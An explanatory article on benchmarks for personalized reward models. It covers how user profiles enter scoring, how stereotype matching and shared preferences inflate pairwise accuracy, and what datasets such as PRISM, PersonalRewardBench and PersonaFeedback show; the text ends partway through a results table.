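# Benchmarks for reward models conditioned on user personas and stated preferences

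## How a reward model is given a user, and what a test of it must compare

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that scores candidate answers to a prompt. Developers use the scores either to train a language model to produce higher-scoring answers, which is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the top-scoring answer from several that a finished language model has written. The reward model stands in for human judges, who are too slow and expensive to consult about every answer.

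An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who asked the question. Personalized reward models also take in information about the user, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. A growing number of benchmarks compare these models' rankings with each user's preferences, and they usually report the share of correct rankings as the main result. That figure is easy to misread because a model can rank two answers correctly without having learned anything about the individual, either because one answer is plainly better or because people of the user's age or country tend to like it.

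### From preference pairs to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x with two answers, one that somebody chose (y⁺) and one that the same person rejected (y⁻). Someone asks how to poach an egg, gets two replies and clicks on one of them. To turn many such clicks into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a number r(x, y), the reward, and derives the probability of a choice from the difference between two rewards:

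P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ maps any difference in reward to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. Training adjusts the model to minimize −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over all pairs. This loss is large when the rejected answer's reward is much higher than the chosen answer's, and close to zero when it is much lower.

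*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical construction of a reward model. A language model converts the prompt x and answer y into a vector, e(x, y), and a final layer, the reward head, takes a weighted sum of its entries: r(x, y) = vᵀe(x, y). The weights v are the same for every user.

The standard test is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the result.

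### Why one reward for everyone falls short

If 70% of users prefer a short answer to some question and 30% prefer a long one, a shared reward fits these data best by scoring the short answer about 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is roughly 0.70. This gap summarizes the population correctly but ranks the answers wrongly for 30% of users. More data of the same kind will not help, because the users really do disagree. Training a language model on this reward makes the problem worse by pushing the model toward higher-scoring answers, so the 30% get short answers too.

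Simulated users make the failure easy to see. Wang and colleagues used a data set with two types of user, one preferring the answer rated higher for helpfulness and the other preferring the answer rated higher for honesty. A small reward model with no user information scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. Their best personalized method scored 75.4% with the same underlying language model. Real people agree with one another much more than these two types do, which helps a shared reward model but complicates any test of personalization.

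### Adding the user to the formula

A personalized reward model replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y | z), where z is the user profile: whatever information about the user the model receives. The Bradley–Terry probability keeps its form:

P(this user picks y⁺) = σ(r(x, y⁺ | z) − r(x, y⁻ | z)).

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so a profile z that raises both by the same amount changes nothing. For z to change the ranking, its effect on each score must depend on the answer's content. For example, "dislikes jargon" must lower the score of a jargon-filled answer relative to the other answer.

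How z gets in depends on the kind of model. A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer and scores each answer separately. The simplest route is to put the profile, as text, in front of the prompt. Another is to compress the user's history into a vector and feed that in, though Wang and colleagues point out that compression can lose detail. A developer can also give each user some parameters of their own. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the reward for user u as

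r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u).

Here V is a small set of scoring directions, w̄ is the set of weights shared across the population, and δ_u is this user's departure from those weights. Setting δ_u to zero recovers a single shared reward, so it is easy to measure what the personal part contributes. But the developer must fit the personal parameters to each user, often from a handful of choices.

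A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Most take the prompt, the user's profile and both answers as input text and name the better answer. Another version takes one answer at a time and converts the probabilities of a positive and a negative verdict into a score. When both answers are shown together, the verdict can depend on which comes first. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which reversing the order changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons.

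A personalized judge needs no training as a reward model, only a general language model and a suitable prompt. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave the model a user profile, a question and two answers, and asked it to choose the answer the user would most likely prefer and to rate its certainty from 1 to 100.

These differences in design can matter more than the profile does. Hong and colleagues trained a scalar model and a pairwise generative model from the same base model, on the same kind of preference data. Without any profile, the scalar model scored 59.5% on their 800 test pairs and the generative model scored 76.9%, a difference of about 17 points. Adding the profile raised the generative model's score by only 5 points, to 81.9%. Ranking such models by final accuracy would therefore mostly reflect differences other than how they handle users.

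Standard reward models are trained only on prompts and answers, so a user profile is an unfamiliar kind of input. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting raw user histories lowered these models' accuracy. A poor result with a profile may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input format.

### What a user profile can contain

Five kinds of information recur. The examples here are invented.

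| Kind of information | Example | What the model still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Woman, 67, lives in Chile, university degree | Nearly everything about her tastes |
| Persona | Retired nurse, sociable, impatient with long explanations, keeps a large garden | Which of these facts bear on the question |
| Stated preference | "Give me the answer first, then the reasons." | Which answer does this better |
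| Past questions | "How do I prune a fig tree?" | What kind of answer she liked |
| Past choices | Picked a three-line reply about figs over a full page | Why she picked it |

Profiles often mix these kinds. Hong and colleagues use a profile with seven coarse facets, including age group, region, the price tier of the user's device, and how often the user has recently liked or disliked answers.

A profile with more facts doesn't necessarily have more relevant ones. Dong and colleagues use the term "persona sparsity" for profiles with little information relevant to the question. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like. If the profile is irrelevant to the choice, even a perfect reader of profiles can only make an informed guess based on what people in general prefer.

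Past choices are hard to interpret, even though they look like the most direct evidence. Two answers usually differ in many respects, and a click does not show which difference decided the choice. The retired nurse may have chosen the short reply for its brevity, or because the long one was wrong about figs. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this problem preference attribution in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. It is worst when data are scarce, and they note that a user often supplies only 5 to 15 pairs.

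A record of a user's past choices also contains the past questions. A model can infer from those questions that the user gardens, for example, and make little use of which answers she chose. Better accuracy with a history in the input therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned what she likes.

### Three ways to be right

Take a 70-year-old who asks how to back up the photographs on his phone, and three versions of the two answers he might get.

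In one version, one reply works and the other refers to a menu that does not exist. Nearly everyone would choose the first, so a reward model can rank it first without a user profile.

In another version both replies work, but one goes step by step in plain language and the other is a terse list of technical commands. The man prefers the plain one. A model that receives his age may get this right through stereotype matching, which means predicting a person's preference from what is typical of, or believed about, people who share their attributes. It may also get it right because his earlier choices show that he likes plain steps. Both methods produce the same ranking, so we can't tell from a correct ranking which one the model used.

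Now suppose he spent forty years as a network engineer and always picks the terse reply. His history predicts this choice, but a guess based on his age would be wrong. Only pairs like this, where the individual's preference differs from both the general view and the group's, clearly distinguish the explanations. They are likely to be a minority of any realistic test. If a stereotype holds for most members of a group, a model that relies on it will be right about most of them, and pairwise accuracy will count those lucky guesses the same as answers based on knowledge of the person.

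Answers in a test can differ in general quality even when its makers try to prevent it. Ma and colleagues built answer pairs around individual users' requirements and tried to make both answers in each pair good by general standards. Their strongest model still ranked 72% to 76% of pairs correctly without a user profile, depending on the subject area. They attribute this to an overlap between what one user wants and what most people consider good advice. In one case, the user's requirement concerned communication with a supervisor, and the answer that met it also followed ordinary workplace etiquette.

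### What to compare

The remedy is to run the model on the same preference pairs several times and change only the profile. Pairwise accuracy with no user information is the profile-free accuracy. From it follow two differences:

- conditioning gain = accuracy with the user's own profile − profile-free accuracy
- user-specific gain = accuracy with the user's own profile − accuracy with another user's profile

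Another run gives the reward model only the demographics from the user's profile, such as age, sex and country. If the model does no better with the full profile, the rest of the profile has added nothing measurable.

All of these need a label for what the user prefers, and benchmarks get their labels from different sources. Ryan and colleagues use the users' own recorded choices, while *PersonaFeedback* (2025) uses human annotators. Ma and colleagues have a language model write one answer to meet a user's requirements and another to avoid them. The scores are calculated the same way in each case, but "correct" means something slightly different.

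Here is a worked example. The numbers are invented.

| Profile supplied | Pairwise accuracy | Correct out of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 700 |
| A stranger's | 73% | 730 |
| The user's own, demographics only | 73.5% | 735 |
| The user's own, complete | 74% | 740 |

A paper that reported only the 74% could overstate how much the model's accuracy depends on knowing the user. The score is 24 points above guessing, but the model gets 20 of those points without any profile. The conditioning gain is the remaining 4 points. A stranger's profile provides 3 of them, so the user-specific gain is 1 point. The full profile adds half a point over demographics alone, or 5 pairs in 1,000.

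A stranger's profile can help partly because people share many preferences. Almost anyone "wants accurate, well-organized answers," for example. Past choices can also serve as worked examples of the task, whoever made them. *Less Is Personal* (2026), a study of personalized text generation, controls for these effects by replacing a user's records with other people's. One version uses records matched for content, and another swaps whole profiles. A model that always had a profile in training may also perform poorly without one, which would make the profile-free accuracy look too low and the conditioning gain too high. One precaution is to train a separate version without user information, as Ma and colleagues did for some of their models.

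A stranger's profile may help in general ways and mislead in particular ones, and the 73% reflects the net effect. The half-point difference between demographics and a stranger's profile therefore cannot be read as the exact size of the stereotype effect. A cleaner test of stereotype matching would use the profile of a stranger with the same demographics as the user.

Judging a small gain also requires counting the pairs whose outcome changed. The step from 730 to 740 could mean that the user's own profile corrected 10 rankings and spoiled none, or that it corrected 60 and spoiled 50. McNemar's test, which Hong and colleagues use to compare results with and without a profile, uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 10 to 0 about once in 500 tries. It would produce a gap at least as large as 60 to 50 about four times in ten, so in that case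 the 1-point gain would not be evidence that the profile helped.

A test needs both gains, because either can mislead alone. For example, a model might score 70% with no profile, 70% with the user's own and 60% with a stranger's. Its user-specific gain is 10 points, so its rankings depend on whose profile it receives, but the user would do just as well with no personalization.

The size of the user-specific gain also depends on how much people disagree. If a user and a stranger would choose differently on 10% of the pairs, a model that predicts both of them perfectly scores 100% with the right profile and 90% with the wrong one, a gain of 10 points. A gain of 1 point would be respectable if people disagreed on 2% of the pairs, but weak if they disagreed on 40%.

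A test should also have different users judge the same answers. Eldagla and colleagues explain that if each simulated user received answers written for that user, a model could score well by detecting which answer had been tailored, using one rule for all users. They therefore had 60 simulated users with planted preferences judge a common pool of answers. Scoring a user's pairs with that user's own fitted reward beat scoring them with another user's by 40 points on average, so the comparison can detect individual preferences. On two collections of real people's choices, the same difference was about zero, though the researchers caution that those data may still contain weaker preferences or ones that their method cannot represent.

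## Tests built from people's own recorded choices

The most direct way to learn what people prefer is to let them choose, because nobody else has to guess their preferences. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from such choices by filtering two public collections, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The way people made their choices in those collections limits what the benchmark can show.

### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

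For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through a platform for paid online studies. Each participant completed a survey about their demographics, personal values and the behavior they wanted from an AI model, and then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community or country.

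In each conversation, the participant typed a prompt, saw answers from up to four of 21 language models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the top-scoring model, and the participant rated two of its answers per turn. The collection contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

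Some of these design choices hide individual taste. The researchers told the models to keep answers within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings, but this left people who love long explanations with little chance to show it. After the first turn, both answers come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues report that these answers are more alike and their scores closer together. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so hardly any answer has ratings from more than one person. That rules out the safeguard of having different users judge a common pool of answers.

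Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The release that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. Visitors did not fill in a survey, and many came to test the models rather than to get help. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with the original PRISM participants, lists Chatbot Arena among the data sets that lack stable user identifiers or rich user context. Ryan's team still groups the votes by user, so if some identifiers cover more than one person, those histories mix several people's tastes.

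### How PersonalRewardBench selects its pairs

PRISM participants gave ratings, so the researchers first converted these into preference pairs. Four rated answers yield six pairs, and they dropped any pair whose scores differed by less than 10 points. They then applied three filters to both collections.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena: pairs (users) | PRISM: pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
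| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Query rated personalizable | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Five judges not unanimous | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

(The starting figure for PRISM appears to count rated answers, not pairs.)

The second filter uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify prompts by whether reasonable people could disagree about which answer is better. It keeps prompts like "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" and removes ones like "What is 2+2?" The model's labels matched the researchers' 83% of the time.

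For the last filter, five language models judged every remaining pair in both orders, with no information about the user. The researchers removed a pair only if all five judges agreed. They describe the surviving pairs as ones on which the judges disagree strongly, but this includes pairs that split them four to one.

This filter keeps both personal preferences and noise, because either can split judges who know nothing about the user. When one answer is warm, the other is brisk, and both are correct, the judges may well split, and the filter rightly keeps the pair. But judges also split when the two answers are nearly identical, as they often are in PRISM's later turns. There is then little to choose between them, and the user might have reversed the 12-point gap on the slider a day later.

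The filter also discards some personal preferences. The researchers removed pairs on which all five judges agreed, even where the user had chosen the other response, because such a choice may be a mistake or deliberate mischief. Sometimes it will be, but if all five judges pick the plain-language steps for the 70-year-old network engineer, the filter also removes his choice of the terse list.

Unanimous judges are presumably right more often than not, so removing the pairs on which all five filtering judges agreed also pushes the accuracy of any similar judge toward 50%. One of the five, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, is also among the models the researchers then evaluate. A reward model that makes different mistakes should lose less accuracy from the filtering, which biases the comparison between judges and reward models in its favor.

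### How SynthesizeMe writes a persona

Ryan's team built the benchmark to test SynthesizeMe, a method that turns a user's past choices into a text prompt. Each user's conversations are sorted by time, then split into the first 50% for training, the next 20% for validation, and the last 30% for testing, where the model must predict the user's choices.

1. A language model reads one of the training prompts with its two answers. Knowing nothing else about the user, it writes down which answer the user might prefer and why. If it names the wrong answer, the method throws the explanation away.
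2. The method does this for ten random subsets of the training choices. It keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's validation choices.
3. From the surviving explanations and choices, the language model writes a persona, a short description of the user and their likely tastes.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the method goes through the training choices another ten times and selects the examples that best predict the validation choices.

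The finished prompt contains the persona and the selected examples. It can be given to a general language model acting as a personalized judge or to a reward model. An automatic optimizer wrote the instructions for step 3 using data from PRISM users, and those instructions also worked on Chatbot Arena.

A click does not reveal why the user made it, so it is sensible to check guessed reasons against choices that were not used to produce them. The check is weak for most of these users, though. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, which leaves one or two for validation. A set of worthless explanations has a 50% chance of matching a single choice, so at least one of ten such sets will almost certainly pass. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs, but several usually come from the same set of ratings, so they carry less information than 22 separate choices would.

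### What the models score

The table below gives pairwise accuracy in percent for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 95% intervals are about ±4 to 6 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1 to 2 points on PRISM.

| Method | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
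| Judge, demographics | – | – | – | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Judge, persona only | 50.9 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Judge, selected past choices only | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Judge, persona and past choices | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
| Best of three earlier personalized reward models | 60.6 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
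| The same, with persona | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| The same, with persona and past choices | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

(In the fifth row, the two smaller models use persona-writing instructions tuned on the 70B model.)

Demographic information had little effect on the judges' accuracy on PRISM. It raised the smallest judge's accuracy by 3.3 points and the middle one's by 1.3, and lowered the largest one's by half a point. If stereotypes about age, country or religion were improving accuracy, the largest and strongest judge should have improved too.

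Past choices helped the 70B judge more, with conditioning gains of 3.4 points on PRISM and 5.3 on Chatbot Arena. The examples seem to account for these gains, since the judge did slightly worse with the persona alone than with no user information. Ryan's team also tested seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. SynthesizeMe raised accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.8 points on PRISM. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, and the researchers suspect that those models had already been trained on the public votes.

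These are gains from conditioning on a user's examples, and the table has no row in which the judge is given another user's examples, so the user-specific gain is unknown. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each added example, but that would happen whether the judge was learning about the person or the task. Reversing the labels in the history would be one way to test whether the judge uses the choices at all.

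The results in the bottom three rows weaken the case for personalization the most. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices of everyone in the collection, except the choices used to score the test users. This model receives no information about the user, yet it beats every judge and every earlier personalized reward model by between 3 and 10 points at each model size. Adding the SynthesizeMe prompt changes its accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, all within the margin of error.

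Part of the lead over the judges probably comes from the filter, and part from thousands of training examples that the judges didn't have. Comparing the bottom three rows with each other avoids both problems, because the training data and test pairs stay the same and only the user information changes. The conditioning gain there is about zero. What these users have in common predicts their choices better than anything the methods extracted about each of them. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern with models that write answers. Participants liked the models more after fine-tuning on PRISM choices, but most of the benefit came from the pooled choices and very little from each person's own.

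### Do the personas describe their users?

A persona could be accurate and still fail to improve predictions, so Ryan and colleagues checked accuracy separately. They used PRISM, whose participants wrote a short statement of what they want from an AI model. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether a participant's statement strongly matched that participant's own persona, and whether it strongly matched a randomly chosen one.

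With the 70B model, 56.1% of true pairings matched, against about 46% to 47% of random pairings, which used a different person's persona. With the 8B model, 50.2% of true pairings matched, and the random rate was about the same as with the 70B model. Only the 70B difference was statistically significant. The 70B model's personas therefore contain some information specific to the individual, which raises the match rate by roughly nine or ten points.

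The PRISM survey helps explain the high rate for strangers. Participants rated the importance of a model being factual, fluent and helpful, on average, between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. The importance of a model reflecting their values averaged 54, and answers varied widely. A persona such as "values accuracy and clear structure" will therefore suit almost everyone. Among the personas that SynthesizeMe wrote for Chatbot Arena users, the largest clusters were about analytical depth and structured information, while only eight personas were about humor.

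The personas do not appear to be demographic stereotypes. When the researchers plotted them by similarity of wording, personas of people from the same age group, religion or region did not cluster together. This is only a visual check, but it is consistent with the weak results for demographics.

### Judges that read only a profile

Scores were much higher in an earlier test, in which Dong and colleagues asked general language models to predict people's choices from a profile, without any past choices, on four data sets. Only one of these, PRISM, is about preferences between AI answers. OpinionQA uses questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Empathetic Conversation uses people's responses to upsetting news articles, and Personal Reddit pairs a profile with responses that do or do not reflect it.

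| Data set | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |

GPT-4 averages 72.5%, but only 65% without Personal Reddit, the easiest data set. The researchers doubt that Personal Reddit measures personalization. If a profile mentions a love of the outdoors and one response is about hiking, the model only has to notice that the two go together. The researchers compare this to textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

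Ryan's team later gave their judges the same prompt with PRISM demographics. Llama 3 70B had scored 72.2% on PRISM in the earlier test, but its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 53.9% in the later one. The newer model is unlikely to be worse, so the most likely explanation is the choice of pairs, since Ryan's team had removed those on which judges agree. If so, the apparent skill at reading profiles in the earlier PRISM test came mostly from recognizing the answer that judges in general favor.

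Dong's team also tested GPT-4 with shorter profiles. On PRISM, it still scored about 71% with only location, education and ethnicity, and between 59% and 61% with just one of those attributes. On OpinionQA, the paper's counts work out to about 58% for each single attribute, compared with 63% for the full profile. For two of the three attributes, the paper also prints higher percentages that do not match its own counts. None of these comparisons includes a run with no profile, so it is hard to say whether a single attribute helped GPT-4 or distracted it from judging the answers on their merits.

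To deal with sparse profiles, the researchers trust the model's judgment only when it rates its certainty at 80 or above. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right on 90.8% of these high-confidence pairs and 70.3% of the rest, but only 120 of 991 pairs met the threshold. On OpinionQA, it was right on 80.4% of high-confidence questions and 60.2% of the rest, with 16% of questions meeting the threshold. Weaker models' certainty ratings did not reliably identify their more accurate answers. GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate on its high-confidence OpinionQA questions than on the rest.

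GPT-4 gave half as many high-confidence OpinionQA answers when profiles had only three attributes, and almost none when they had one. This suggests that its confident predictions depend on the profile, but GPT-4 was prompted to lower its certainty when a profile offers little evidence, so the drop may only show that it followed instructions. The better answer in the 120 confident PRISM pairs could still have been obvious without a profile. Running the same pairs without one would show whether it was.

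To compare GPT-4 with people given the same profiles, the researchers had three crowd workers predict the answer to each of 300 OpinionQA questions and took the majority vote. The majority vote was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, a difference of three questions. Neither did much better than a coin flip, so the profiles apparently do not contain enough information to predict the answers.

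### Thirty-two annotators who judged the same answers

PRISM and Chatbot Arena rarely show the same answers to two people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the dialogue-research conference SIGDIAL, instead had three annotators judge each pair of answers. Its 32 trained annotators compared answers from a public Anthropic data set, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task and could choose A, B or neutral, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

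The researchers then asked language models to predict each annotator's verdicts from one to eight of that person's earlier judgments. They also ran the models with judgments from other annotators.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with other annotators' examples | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Judge with the annotator's own examples | 47.7% | 51.5% |

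(The second and third rows leave out pairs for which the swap was impossible, about 16% of the total.)

The user-specific gains of 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness are both statistically significant, which is evidence that the models learned something about the individual. For helpfulness, the gain over having no examples is smaller, because other people's examples made the models perform worse.

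These are averages over many settings, including poor ones. The best setup the researchers recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples, reached 58.1% and 55.8%, which is 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. In that setup, each example included a transcript of the annotator explaining the decision aloud while watching a replay. The spoken reasons helped on both tasks, presumably because they contain information that the choice alone does not. Logs of clicks and reading times made predictions worse.

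To see what the models had learned about the annotators, He and colleagues looked at the judgments in which an annotator disagreed with the majority, a bit over a fifth of the total. A method that always predicts the majority gets none of these right. The models got 36% to 37% right, only slightly better than the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random.

The researchers also compared the models with a rule that ignores the answers and always predicts the label a given annotator uses most often. The models did not beat this rule by a statistically significant margin on either task. Annotators differed a lot in how readily they chose neutral, and the ten who worked on both tasks were consistent about it across the two. Some of the individual signal may therefore reflect how people use the answer form rather than which answers they prefer. A benchmark like PersonalRewardBench,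 where every pair has a winner, does not reward a model for knowing that someone often chooses neutral.

On both tasks, the annotators who disagreed most often with the others were also the hardest to predict. A personalized reward model would matter most for these people.

### How consistent people are with themselves

All these scores treat the recorded choice as the right answer, but people change their minds, misread things and sometimes do not care. Disagreement between people does not show how common this is. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, for instance, reports that domain experts disagreed substantially about exact scores for product ideas but less about coarse selections, and interprets this as structured difference rather than random noise. Measuring noise directly requires asking the same person the same question twice.

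*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it "much better," and 58.6% when they had first called it "slightly better."

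It is tempting to read 68% as the highest accuracy a model could reach, but the ceiling can be higher. Suppose that a user picks the answer they usually favor with probability p each time, independently of the time before. Two sittings then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

while a perfect predictor, which always names the favored answer, is right with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, 68% agreement means p = 0.8, and the ceiling is 80%. At the other extreme, the user might have a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and flip a coin on the other 64%. That also gives 68% agreement, but now the ceiling is 68%. Any other mixture falls in between. For the "much better" pairs the same reasoning gives a ceiling between 74% and 85%.

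With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 78%. Participants could also answer "about the same," and doing so on the second visit was presumably counted as a failure to agree. On the other hand, the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially, so participants had more to base their choices on than people do in PRISM's later turns.

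On pairs with a "much better" answer, a general language model given the participant's personal information predicted the choice 59.6% of the time. A reward model that the researchers trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. This model also takes each user's information as input, but it weights the features of an answer the same way for everyone. Its accuracy comes close to the bottom of the estimated range, so individual weights may not explain much more.

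PRISM-X has a larger sample but a looser check of people's consistency. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to four models, then both rate and rank the conversations. A participant's ratings and ranking named the same favorite 68.8% of the time. A language model that saw the same conversations and the participant's profile named the favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Over all pairs of conversations, ignoring ties, the reported rank correlations imply that participants agreed with themselves about 78% of the time and the model agreed with them about 61% of the time. Noise in the participants' answers clearly does not account for the model's whole shortfall. However, the participants gave both answers in one sitting, so their consistency over days or weeks is probably lower. Their general wishes were more stable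 than their choices of favorite, with 92% agreeing that the statement they had written two years earlier still reflected what they wanted from an AI model.

The original PRISM ratings include repeats only by accident. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in which one participant had rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers argue that ratings like the first person's reflect no preference at all, while ratings like the second's reflect a judgment formed on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind.

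PersonalRewardBench accepts a 10-point gap as a preference, but in a fifth of these greeting cases the same person's scores for much the same thing differed by more than that. Greetings are an extreme case, and two answers are easier to compare on the same screen than on different days. Nobody has measured the ceiling for PersonalRewardBench's filtered PRISM pairs. It is probably lower than for the pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because the PRISM answers are short and often alike.

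Noise of this kind also makes gains look smaller. If people choose their favored answer 80% of the time, a model that identifies the favored answer with accuracy a will get a measured score of

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a,

so every difference between two models shrinks to three-fifths of its real size. The 70B judge's gain of 3.4 points from past choices on PRISM would then correspond to nearly 6 points in predicting what people usually favor. The fine-tuned reward model is harder to excuse. A real gain of 5 points from the persona would still appear as 3 points, which the PRISM test would probably have detected, and the measured changes were between −1.2 and +0.5.

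## Labels supplied on the user's behalf by annotators and simulated users

Recorded choices are scarce as well as noisy. When a new model produces new answers, researchers can't know which of them a PRISM participant would have picked without recruiting that person again. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by using third-person labels, in which annotators or a language model judge what a described user would prefer. These labels are cheap, and researchers can produce them for any pair of answers. But the described user usually doesn't exist, so no real user can point out a wrong label.

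### Nine annotators choose for an invented user

Tao, Zhu and colleagues released *PersonaFeedback* in 2025. It has 8,298 test cases, each with a persona, a question and two answers. The team started from the profiles of 20 real people, which covered demographics, personality type, occupation and relationships. They produced 1,700 personas by recombining these elements and adding details such as eating habits, travel patterns and favorite tools. Annotators screened out the implausible ones. The researchers then hand-picked 200 personas for the benchmark and kept the other 1,500 for training.

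About half of the cases use questions written for one persona. A language model picks public posts and reviews that would interest the persona, and these serve as its "memories." Another step infers traits from a random sample of the memories, and a generator writes a question that someone with those traits might ask. Annotators removed unnatural questions, such as one about using gardening knowledge to optimize software architecture. The remaining cases use general questions from a Chinese collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers narrowed 30,000 of these to 1,600 open-ended questions and matched them to personas by occupation, background or personality.

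For every question, a language model wrote three answers: one using the core profile and the traits relevant to the question, one with 80% of the profile hidden, and one with no profile. Nine annotators then read the persona, tried to imagine themselves as that user, and picked the answer that suited the user best and was most helpful. The majority's pick counted as the correct answer.

An easy pair consists of this pick and an answer that is generic or does not fit the persona. For the other tiers, four language models rewrote the answers to make them slightly more or less personal and helpful, with instructions to keep the word count the same. The nine annotators judged random pairs of these rewrites. In one medium pair, a user asks how to cheer up. The chosen answer recommends philosophy books from the old bookstores on Fuzhou Road in Shanghai and a walk in a particular park, while the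 rejected one recommends philosophical reading in general.

The researchers sorted these pairs by Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P is the share of annotator pairings that agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. They called a pair medium if κ was above 0.6 and hard if it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and they discarded the rest. Fleiss's kappa usually describes a whole set of items. If we apply it to a single pair of answers and set P_e to 0.5, a 9–0 vote gives 1, an 8–1 vote gives 0.56 and a 7–2 vote gives only 0.22. On that reading, even the "hard" pairs are ones on which eight of nine annotators agreed.

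Tao and colleagues keep only pairs on which people who have read the persona agree. For PersonalRewardBench, Ryan's team instead removed pairs on which judges who knew nothing about the user were unanimous, and so kept a lot of noise. Tao and colleagues' labels are much cleaner, but their filter removes every case in which two careful readers imagined the same user differently. A real person is most likely to depart from the obvious reading of their profile in those cases.

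### What models score on PersonaFeedback

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for some of the models, all from early 2025 or before. Every model received the persona.

| Model | Specific, easy | Specific, medium | Specific, hard | General, easy | General, medium | General, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of pairs* | 1,108 | 1,667 | 1,682 | 1,510 | 1,321 | 1,010 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 71.1 |
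| o3-mini, a reasoning model | 91.8 | 77.5 | 68.6 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 70.5 |
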